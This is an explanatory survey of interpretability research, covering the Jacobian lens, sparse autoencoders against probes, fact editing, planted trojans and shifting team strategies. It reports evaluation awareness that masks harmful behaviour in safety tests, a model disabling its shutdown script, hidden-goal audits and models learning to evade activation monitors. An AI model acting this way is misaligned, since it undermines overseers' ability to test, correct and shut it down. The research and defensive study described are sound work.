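The Jacobian lens measures how a small change in an activation would affect the last layer. If raising one coordinate by 0.1 raises some coordinate of the last layer by 0.2, the corresponding entry is 2. Together, these rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts, and over the current and all later tokens, to get a single matrix J for each layer:

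Jacobian lens(h) = logit lens(Jh)

The averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model likely to say from its effect in one particular text. If J leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses lenses to look for hidden behaviours added by fine-tuning, calculated J from only 300 short passages. Once J is calculated, each reading takes one matrix multiplication.

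In one experiment, the Anthropic team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. At a token in the middle of the sentence, the lens gave "nine" in some of the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another experiment, the team told the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens gave "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

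They also split each concept's direction into a part that a few of the lens's directions could account for and a remainder. The first part made up only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. A probe could therefore detect a concept accurately from the remainder, roughly 93% of the variance, and miss the part that determines what the model reports.

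The lens works only in some layers. In Sonnet 4.5, these run from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Readings from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers show only the token the model is about to produce. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it can't directly represent a word like "photoperiodism" that the model splits into several. Results on other models are mixed, and one forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that the method did not work on GPT-2.

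In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and largely discards the clusters that produce poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they describe the work as preliminary.

### Testing readings on hidden information

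Researchers are now using the lens to look for information that does not appear in a model's output. In Anthropic's safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model's output had expressed no suspicion of a test. When the researchers ablated the corresponding directions, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that had otherwise stayed hidden, so its behaviour depended on these directions.

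*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well such readings predict behaviour, using a model built for the purpose. The researchers compared 22 readings, each based on the total probability that the lens gave to a group of related words. They took the range of layers from Anthropic's paper instead of choosing it to fit their own data, because with so many possible combinations of words and layers, one could easily seem to work by chance.

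*Silent Dissent* (2026) studied language model agents that give up their original position when other agents disagree. The researchers checked whether a name the original position depended on was still among the lens's top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They subtracted the rate for a control name, since some names might rank highly anyway. The agents still represented the original premise after giving way, though the readings alone do not show whether this affects what they do next.

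## How the approaches compare in scale, coverage, cost and reliability

The main studies of 2023 looked at models of very different sizes and explained very different amounts of them:

| Study | Largest model | Unit explained | What it covered | Human labour | Main measure and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | Neuron | All 307,200 MLP neurons | Almost none per neuron | Explanation score: 0.8 or more for under 1% of neurons |
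| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model with 512 neurons | SAE feature | The MLP layer | One person rated 412 activation intervals | Loss recovered: 79% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-410M | SAE feature | Mainly the residual stream, one layer at a time | Little | Explanation score: better than other directions in early layers |
| Conmy and colleagues | GPT-2 small (about 120 million) | Connection between components | One task at a time | Choosing prompts, interpreting the circuit | Match to known circuits (ROC area): 0.85 to 0.98 |
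| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Attention head or MLP layer | Choosing the letter of an answer | Most of the analysis | Share of positive contributions from 45 components: 80% |
| Wu, Geiger and colleagues | Alpaca (7 billion) | Variable in an algorithm | One comparison task | Proposing the algorithms | Agreement after swaps: 0.90 |
| Zou and colleagues | Llama 2 (70 billion) | Direction | One concept at a time | Choosing the concept and 5 to 128 examples | Accuracy on TruthfulQA: 69.8% |
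| Marks and Tegmark | Llama 2 (70 billion) | Direction | Truth of simple statements | Preparing labelled statements | Effect of adding or subtracting the direction: 0.81 and 0.95 |

Researchers asked the narrowest questions about the largest models. Lieberum's group studied how Chinchilla, once it has the answer to a multiple-choice question, produces the matching letter. The two groups that used Llama 2 looked for one concept at a time. Only OpenAI tried to explain every neuron in a language model, and most of its explanations were poor.

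### Why the scores have no common scale

The results in the last column can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. An explanation score applies to a written description, loss recovered to a reconstruction, faithfulness to a set of components on one task, and probe accuracy to a direction used as a classifier. Researchers could also get a perfect score on any of these measures without understanding the model. A description can predict a neuron's activations exactly even if the neuron has no effect on the output. An SAE that copies every neuron recovers all of the loss. A circuit that contains the whole model is perfectly faithful, and a probe can read information that the model never uses.

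The percentages also depend on which loss counts as 0% recovered. In the earlier example, the loss was 3.0 normally, 3.21 with the SAE's reconstruction and 4.0 with the layer's activations set to zero, so the reconstruction recovered 79%. If the baseline had instead been to replace the activations with their average, and this had raised the loss only to 3.5, the same reconstruction would have scored 58%.

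The same SAE can score very differently on a single measure, depending on how its features are weighted. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that the average explanation score usually counts every feature equally, however often it is active. A hypothetical SAE might have 9,000 features that each respond to one rare pair of words, and 1,000 uninterpretable features that account for essentially all of the reconstruction. If the word-pair features score 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.9. But if each word-pair feature is active on one token in 100,000 and each of the others on one in ten, an average weighted by how often features are active is about 0.001.

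Bricken and colleagues tried to guide their work with a single number, the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and its activations, on the theory that the best decomposition should have the shortest description. This total did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed, and an SAE with hundreds of active features per token could score better on it than a much sparser one. They instead used several signals, including their own reading of the features. Korznikov and colleagues later supported this caution by finding that SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction quality can differ greatly in how many true directions they recover.

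### The price of simulating a whole layer

One way to connect two of these measures would be to simulate every feature in a layer from its explanation and see how much of the loss this recovers. A high score would then require both good explanations and good coverage. Anthropic's 2023 estimate for this test was $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features and one text of 4,096 tokens. The simplest version needs a separate prediction for every feature at every token:

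100,000 × 4,096 ≈ 410 million predictions

The estimate implies a price of about $30 to $60 per million predictions. One text is not enough to judge a layer, and a thousand texts of this length would have cost $12.5 million to $25 million.

The cost is proportional to the price of the simulating model. At $1 per million predictions, one text would cost about $410 and a thousand about $410,000. At 10 cents, a thousand would cost about $41,000, which a well-funded group could afford for one layer but perhaps not for every layer of a large model. If 100 of the 100,000 features are active on a typical token, 99.9% of the predictions should be zero. Skipping those would save most of the money, but it would mean assuming that the explanations never predict activity where a feature is inactive. Bricken's group saved money in a smaller test by having Claude predict a feature's activations on all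 60 snippets in one call, although the researchers thought separate calls would have been better.

Studying concepts that someone has already named is much cheaper. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a small commercial model write example texts for less than $0.00006 each, so 144 training examples for one concept cost less than a cent. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled SAE features by comparing the activations of 131,000 features with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, rather than by asking a language model to explain the features. They reported that for most of the sites, the whole experiment, including tests of steering, took less than 24 hours on a single node of H100 graphics processors.

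Research agents save labour but do not necessarily make explanations cheaper. Goodfire's agents designed and ran experiments on individual neurons, which a person would otherwise have had to do. Each experiment uses more computation, so the cost per neuron can rise even as tokens get cheaper.

### Locating a fact does not show where to edit it

A correct explanation of a model should help someone do something with it. One test is whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps someone change that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) ran this test with causal tracing and ROME, two methods that other researchers had introduced together.

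Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model may assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability to 0.001. They then restore the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability comes back. If it rises to 0.47, the tracing effect is

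(0.47 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.51

A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

ROME changes a fact by editing the matrix that turns one MLP layer's neuron activations into a vector added to the residual stream. The edit changes the layer's output when the prompt mentions the subject, so that the model gives the new answer, while disturbing other facts as little as possible. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, ROME normally edits layer 6, which was chosen using causal tracing results averaged over many facts.

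An average can hide large differences between facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts known to GPT-J and found that many seemed to be stored well outside the layers researchers usually edit, for instance in layers 16 to 20. They then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at nine different layers, and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of that answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The strength of a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there worked. The correlation was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative, at −0.13, in layer 6. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

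Part of the reason may be that there was little variation to explain, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But the result was similar with ordinary fine-tuning of the same weights, where success varied more. The researchers also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Across all these experiments, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. That maximum came from forcing the right answer, the experiment that most closely resembles causal tracing.

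Hase and colleagues suggest that several layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing would then correctly identify where a fact passes through the model, but not which layer to edit. It had already pointed to the last token of the subject as the best position for an edit. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and models no larger than GPT-J. Still, many interpretability papers support a claim about what a component does by changing it and observing the expected effect. If an edit works almost anywhere, its success is weak evidence that the researchers chose the right place.

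### Can people find a planted flaw?

Another way to test a tool is to hide a flaw in a model and see whether the tool helps people find it. This avoids the common problem of not knowing the right answer, because the researchers planted the flaw themselves. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with an image classifier in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, but they didn't test any of the language model methods compared here.

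The researchers planted 12 trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong answer, by fine-tuning an image classifier on images with false labels. When a picture had a smiley emoji anywhere in it, the classifier labeled it a bullfrog 95.8% of the time. Other triggers were visual styles, such as a texture of jellybeans, or ordinary objects, such as a fork. The classifier still did nearly as well as before on normal images, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the trojans.

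The researchers first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier. They gave these tools images that already contained the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown flaw would not have. Most still struggled to do better than a simple edge detector. The researchers then tested nine tools that generate or assemble images likely to produce the wrong answer. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. People who saw the output of a single tool chose correctly at most half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and no tool helped much with the style triggers. People did best when they saw the output of all nine tools, though this lead was not statistically significant.

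Images based on individual internal neurons strongly linked to the wrong answer were less useful for finding the trigger than images based on the output neuron for that answer. Casper and colleagues think this is because a trigger usually affects many neurons, and because the neurons' other roles are distracting. They note that real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, since training on false labels tends to create unusually strong associations.

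### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

By 2025, researchers had started comparing SAEs with simple alternatives on practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they picked the SAE features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on those features alone. They expected this to help when data was poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

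Comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe on the test data would favour whichever type had more attempts. The researchers therefore selected the method that did best on separate validation data for each task, then compared test performance with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Including them did not help on average with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when up to half the labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

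SAE probes can go wrong by including irrelevant features. In one task, a probe had to recognise the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in altered ones. One of its eight features was for mentions of living rooms, but another was for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the result a little. SAEs with more active features per token also made better probes, even though sparsity is supposed to make features meaningful. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, by the paper's two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness on such tasks.

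Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how well probes detect requests for harmful help, a task that matters for safety. They trained the probes on Gemma 2 9B with harmful and harmless prompts, some of them disguised. A harmful request might include a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's safeguards, while a prompt that looked harmful might only ask how many words a sentence contained. The final test used different prompts and new disguises. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.999. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new disguises, where the researchers had expected SAEs to have the advantage.

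To find out whether the problem lay in the features or the reconstruction, the group also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe scored about 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 lower on new ones, so the SAE had discarded information that was useful mainly on the new prompts. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap between SAE probes and the ordinary probe.

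SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated the two sets of prompts responded to question marks, which led the researchers to realise that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe as well. Kantamneni's group found that simpler methods could uncover similar problems in their datasets, such as reading the texts that an ordinary probe scores highest.

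Marks, who had studied directions for truth with Tegmark, objected that these experiments do not test the central claims about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because that also requires the concept to depend on only a few features. He considered a probe used only as a classifier to be an alternative to interpretability, so its success would make the whole field, not just SAEs, look less necessary. Nanda, a co-author of both studies, replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

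### The same methods ranked twice

AxBench compares methods on both detecting and steering concepts, so it shows directly how much a ranking depends on the task. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from published labels of SAE features and tested each method on two Gemma 2 models. For detection, the methods had to pick out texts about a concept, including from texts that used a related word in another sense. For steering, a language model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the user's instruction (i), and for fluency (f). The final score was the harmonic mean:

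score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points in the three categories scores 1.5 overall. A zero in any category makes the overall score zero, as happens when steering is strong enough to ruin the answer.

| Method | Detection (ROC area) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Small trained changes to the weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
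| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. An SAE feature chosen with labelled examples was a far better detector than one chosen by its published label, but slightly worse for steering. The detection scores call for some caution. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, scored 0.914, so many of the texts must have been easy to recognise by their vocabulary.

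Wu and colleagues acknowledged that bad labels were partly responsible for the SAEs' results. Jørgensen and Hansen tested how much better SAEs could do with labels from the Stack Exchange tags, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several sites, SAE features steered about as well as the LoRA result in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting. But they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, after discarding features that seemed unlikely to affect the output. This shows that some SAE features steer well, but finding a good feature for any concept a user asks for is harder. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because they were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in products.

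Researchers have turned other practical tests into shared benchmarks. SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, includes one based on an earlier attempt to make a model forget dangerous biological knowledge. In that attempt, suppressing SAE features worked less well than simpler methods.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most of these comparisons use SAEs for the wrong tasks. In detection, steering and unlearning, the researcher starts with a known concept. SAEs are at a disadvantage there because their reconstructions contain less information than the original activations, and prompts are hard to beat because developers train models to follow instructions. SAEs are more useful, they argue, for finding concepts the researcher hasn't already specified. For example, researchers have used them to find which themes in headlines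 predict how many readers click, and what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. A probe can't find concepts this way, because researchers have to choose the concept before they train it.

The distinction fits the results well, as well as DeepMind's experience, in which SAEs failed as detectors but revealed the stray question marks. However, Peng and colleagues mainly show that SAEs succeed and fail at different kinds of task, not that they are the best method for discovery. One researcher who replied to Marks thought it unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to a model's internals nor expensive training beforehand.

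Audits for hidden goals test this claim more directly. Researchers train a model to pursue an objective that it does not reveal, and investigators try to discover it. Marks, who helped to run one of these audits, reported that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had thought. Searching the data also worked well in Anthropic's 2026 test of natural language autoencoders. But outside auditors may not have access to a company's training data, which the autoencoders did not need.

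Marks expects only about 35% of interpretability's value to come from finding problems that nobody anticipated. He puts more weight on cases where people know what they want to remove from a model but have no data that isolates it. He and his colleagues used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, which made the task a less convincing demonstration. Marks still thinks the approach could succeed on harder cases, where there is no list of words to delete.

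## What researchers expected of interpretability, and how the main teams changed course

Anthropic hoped to one day show that a model would never behave in certain dangerous ways. OpenAI hoped that AI systems would do the interpreting, along with much other safety research. The leading teams of 2023 did not take up interpretability to beat simpler methods at classifying and steering text. Since then, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both turned from trying to fully understand a model to problems they can work on now.

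### Olah's hope for a complete list of features

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wanted researchers to be able to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary tests can't support such a claim because they measure average performance on familiar kinds of input, while the claim covers every input, including the worst case, and nobody can test them all. But a network has a limited number of features, and Olah suggested that a full list of them might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over", so that they could check the features instead of the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues called this ambition enumerative safety.

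Olah described the idea as vague and highly speculative, and it depended on solving both superposition and the problem of scale. A large model might have too many features to study one by one, so he hoped they would be organised. Some language models, for example, seem to have a family of neurons for "token X in language Y". Someone who understands the family does not need to study every neuron in it, much as one can understand a large database without reading every entry. Some features also recur in different networks, so work on one model might carry over to others.

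Olah also explained why Anthropic began with small parts rather than the behaviours it cared about. Anyone who starts from a plausible hypothesis can easily find false support for it. Suppose one layer of an image classifier has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but none for dogs' heads. A linear probe can combine these detectors to pick out dogs very accurately, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the layer has a dog detector. Researchers can check a statement about a small enough circuit almost as they would check mathematics, and Olah wanted to be able to break any larger claim down into such statements.

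### Automated interpreters and high-level concepts

OpenAI saw its neuron explanations as a step towards automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In July 2023 the company announced that it would try to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, with automated interpretability as part of the plan. The method was attractive because it should improve by itself. As models became harder to understand, the models explaining them would also become more capable.

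Olah thought using AI to automate interpretability might turn out to be the best way forward, but he had reservations. He disliked it partly on aesthetic grounds, comparing it to the four colour theorem, which computers have proved in a way that no person can follow. His more serious concern was that people who rely on an AI system to check whether AI systems are safe have to trust that system. Ways around this problem might make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods, when an independent check was most needed. He was more comfortable with AI speeding up the research while people verified the important parts.

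Zou and colleagues disagreed with Anthropic about where to start. They compared their approach to neuroscience that studies patterns of activity across many neurons, and argued that single neurons and circuits are the wrong level for explaining something as complex as dishonesty. They could therefore look for honesty in a 70-billion-parameter model without first solving superposition. Olah's example of the dog detector is a warning about this kind of search. The lie detector built by Zou and colleagues partly confirmed the problem, since it also reacted when a model merely discussed a lie.

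### Casper and Segerie's criticisms

In February 2023 Stephen Casper published a series of 12 posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He argued that if a main goal of interpretability research was to help align highly intelligent systems in high-stakes settings, it should already be producing tools that helped with real problems. Engineers working on such problems made little use of interpretability tools. Casper also wanted better ways to measure progress, and in May he went on the podcast AXRP and discussed his test, which used planted trojans.

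One reader of *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* replied that researchers might lack tools even if they had a good plan, because the plan could depend on components they were still developing. He worried more that people might be working on interpretability because they vaguely felt it had to be useful somehow, or because it was interesting and prestigious.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) went further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He disputed almost all of the ways interpretability could make AI safer on a long list compiled by Nanda, including auditing models for deception. He wrote that researchers mostly explained behaviour after seeing it and rarely predicted anything. He thought it would be better to pursue each safety goal directly than to hope one research programme would serve them all. He also argued that successful interpretability research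 might do harm by helping companies build more capable systems. Segerie admitted that he deliberately overstated some claims so that readers would argue with specific points.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that Segerie's argument was the wrong way to think about new science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. That is a fair point, but it applies equally well to almost any basic research, so it doesn't show how much of the field's effort interpretability deserved. Another researcher pointed out that any technique for building aligned models could also help companies build more capable ones. Segerie later became more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but stood by his view of the field's priorities.

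### What a list of features could prove

Enumerative safety is the idea that researchers could use a list of a model's features to show, for example, that the model will never deliberately lie.

Researchers first have to know that the list of features is complete. If the features reconstructed every activation exactly, there would be no remainder that could contain others. In practice, sparse autoencoders leave a substantial error, and larger ones keep finding new concepts in it.

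The claim about lying has to hold on every input, so the descriptions of the features also have to. Even OpenAI's highest-scoring neuron explanations fell well short of this.

Even with a complete and accurate list of features, finding one for lying would not show that the model lies, because a model also needs such a feature to summarise a crime novel. Elhage and colleagues recognised this in 2022, and suggested it would be useful to show that such features play no part in certain circuits. Researchers would then have to examine how features interact. A billion features form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and a behaviour may depend on many more than two features. Unless the features are organised in the way Olah hoped, the search would be finite but far too long to be practical. Researchers would also have to define "deliberately" in terms of features and circuits, which Olah did not know how to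 do.

*The limited upside of interpretability* argues more generally that an agent's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, and that the most efficient way to predict it may be to run the agent in exactly those surroundings. This is a good reason not to expect detailed forecasts from a model's internals. But guaranteeing that a model will never do a particular thing requires less than forecasting its behaviour in detail. A programmer doesn't need to predict every sum people will type into a calculator to show that it never deletes files.

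A network could also, in principle, hide deceptive behaviour so well that nobody could distinguish it from harmless randomness, much as nobody can read a well-encrypted message. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts this but argues that networks produced by ordinary training are a special class, unlikely to work this way. If so, a guarantee would rest on both the list and a theory of what training produces.

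An incomplete list can still support claims that something is present. If researchers find a feature that makes a model lie, and ablating it stops the lying, it hardly matters how many other features they have missed. Claims that something is absent are much weaker. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism. If c is the chance that their search would find such a mechanism, then after finding nothing they should put the remaining chance at

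0.1 × (1 − c) / (0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9)

| Chance that the search would find the mechanism | Remaining chance that it exists |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The first row is roughly where Anthropic stood in 2025, assuming that the mechanism depends on one feature and that every feature is equally likely to be on the list. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that it had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, while even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Assuming a single feature is too pessimistic, because a dangerous mechanism might involve many features and finding one could be enough to expose it. But assuming that every feature is equally likely to be found is too optimistic, because SAEs tend to find common features first and would probably find a mechanism that operates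 only in rare circumstances among the last.

### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei called for something like a brain scan, a checkup with a high probability, though no guarantee, of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would use it alongside other methods, much as a doctor uses one MRI scan to diagnose a disease and another to see whether the treatment is working. He was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

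Amodei was optimistic partly because Anthropic had just published its attribution graphs, and partly because several teams in an audit had found a flaw planted in a model, some with the help of interpretability tools. But he accepted that a gap remained between theory and practical value. He wrote that researchers would still face the question "So what?" even if they knew every concept and circuit in a model.

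He also worried that time was short, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He found it unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems worked. He urged other companies and academics to do more interpretability research, and urged governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices. He also argued that restricting chip exports to China could give democracies a lead, and that they could use part of it to make interpretability more reliable before building the most powerful systems.

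Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) responded the following month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that years of mechanistic work had given little insight into how AI systems behave, because the work assumes that a very complex system can be reduced to mechanisms simple enough for a person to understand. They recommended starting with high-level representations, as Zou and colleagues had in *Representation Engineering*, which Dan Hendrycks co-wrote. Google DeepMind's announcement in March that it was giving SAEs a lower priority lent support to their case. But mechanistic work had given some insight, since Anthropic had just used attribution graphs to explain part of a commercial model's reasoning.

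### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had already lowered his expectations. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarised the change as one from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". On 1 December his team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering, and gave its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

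The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress. Superposition remained a problem, and SAEs had an error that did not seem to be going away. Backup components made ablations hard to interpret. Models had also started to reason at length, call tools and hold long conversations, so researchers had much more complicated computation to explain. Work on models that are interpretable by design had made some progress, but there was no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

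Nanda and his colleagues think a network has some clear structure, which drives much of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. Their successes came from studying the clear structure, and they are content to leave the messy rules unexplained or find ways to limit their effects. This is a sensible way to explain typical behaviour, but it would not support the kind of guarantee Olah had hoped for, because a rare and dangerous behaviour could depend on the messy rules.

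The Google DeepMind team also thought they had measured their progress badly. For much of 2024 they had tried to make SAEs more accurate for a given sparsity, but nobody could say how small the error had to be, or what a smaller one would make possible. They learned more by trying SAEs on practical tasks, and found that SAEs did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. The team now recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety, then a "proxy task" that can be measured on today's models and would show progress towards that goal. They advise trying the simplest methods first. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team recommends checking after about two weeks whether it has led to anything they can test.

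The DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them. The vector might also have contained concepts related to bad behaviour and so caused some of it. The DeepMind researchers did not think this had happened, but they recommended checking for it.

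In another case, the simplest method solved the problem without any access to the model's internals. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro some maths problems and a notice that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when they had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

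DeepMind's team has kept much of its earlier work. It still uses SAEs to find things nobody thought to look for, still looks for better methods, and released Gemma Scope 2 later the same month. The researchers' own list of objections includes whether they were just giving up, and they answered, "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". But they want ambitious reverse-engineering to continue as one approach among several, provided that researchers judge it by its results on real tasks.

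In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Ngo repeated his argument against Segerie that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, especially before developing them, and that demanding results within ten years would discourage such work. He complained that much of AI safety had settled for small improvements. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risk even if they never solved the whole problem. Hendrycks thanked Nanda for being open about the change but added that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

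*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the new approach on more practical grounds. Methods that look inside a model take more resources than methods that only read its output, yet under the new approach both have to compete on the same tasks. Research then survives only if it wins that comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. DeepMind's team would partly accept this, since it allows understanding itself to be the task. For example, researchers can hide a goal in a model and test whether others find it, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

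### Gao's case for full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing for himself rather than for OpenAI's interpretability team. He compared pragmatic methods to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. A debugger shows the state of the whole program and reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know about. Gao expects ambitious interpretability to have the same advantage for finding out whether a model is scheming, because the model's behaviour alone may fit several explanations.

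He also argues that the most powerful systems will probably look very different from current models, and that knowing why a safety method works helps researchers judge whether it will still work on a new kind of system. If they know only that it has worked so far, they may get no warning before it fails.

Gao agrees with DeepMind that research needs regular feedback, but thinks the older programme has it. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations, or test a circuit with causal scrubbing, and measure how much the model's performance drops. He wrote that the strictest versions of these tests give every existing method a score of exactly zero, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. DeepMind's team would ask what a better score makes possible. Gao answers with a long-term plan in which researchers would learn from an interpretable version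 of GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He considers weight-sparse models a step in this direction because their circuits can be simple enough to understand in a day. He accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

Someone replying to Gao's post questioned whether the goal made sense. They argued that no person could hold all the detail of a large AI system in mind. Answering one question at a time would not avoid the problem, because being certain of any answer would mean showing that nothing elsewhere in the system undermined it. If an answer only has to be fairly reliable, the goal is no longer so different from DeepMind's.

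Another reader thought that deeper understanding would be harder for a model to evade. If developers use a simple internal signal to detect bad behaviour and then train the model to avoid setting it off, the model may learn to hide the signal instead of behaving better. Full understanding might keep working for longer under such training, and would give developers more ways to correct the cause of the bad behaviour. This is probably the best practical reason for keeping some ambitious research going. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people still work on reverse engineering.

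### Anthropic turns to present-day safety

Anthropic had been the main organization pursuing the older goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that its interpretability team had historically focused on this goal, but that the team's priorities had changed substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research that should help with AI safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

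DeepMind's team had emphasised its disappointment with existing methods, while Lindsey gives more weight to changes in the models. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants to develop and test monitors that read a model's activations directly.

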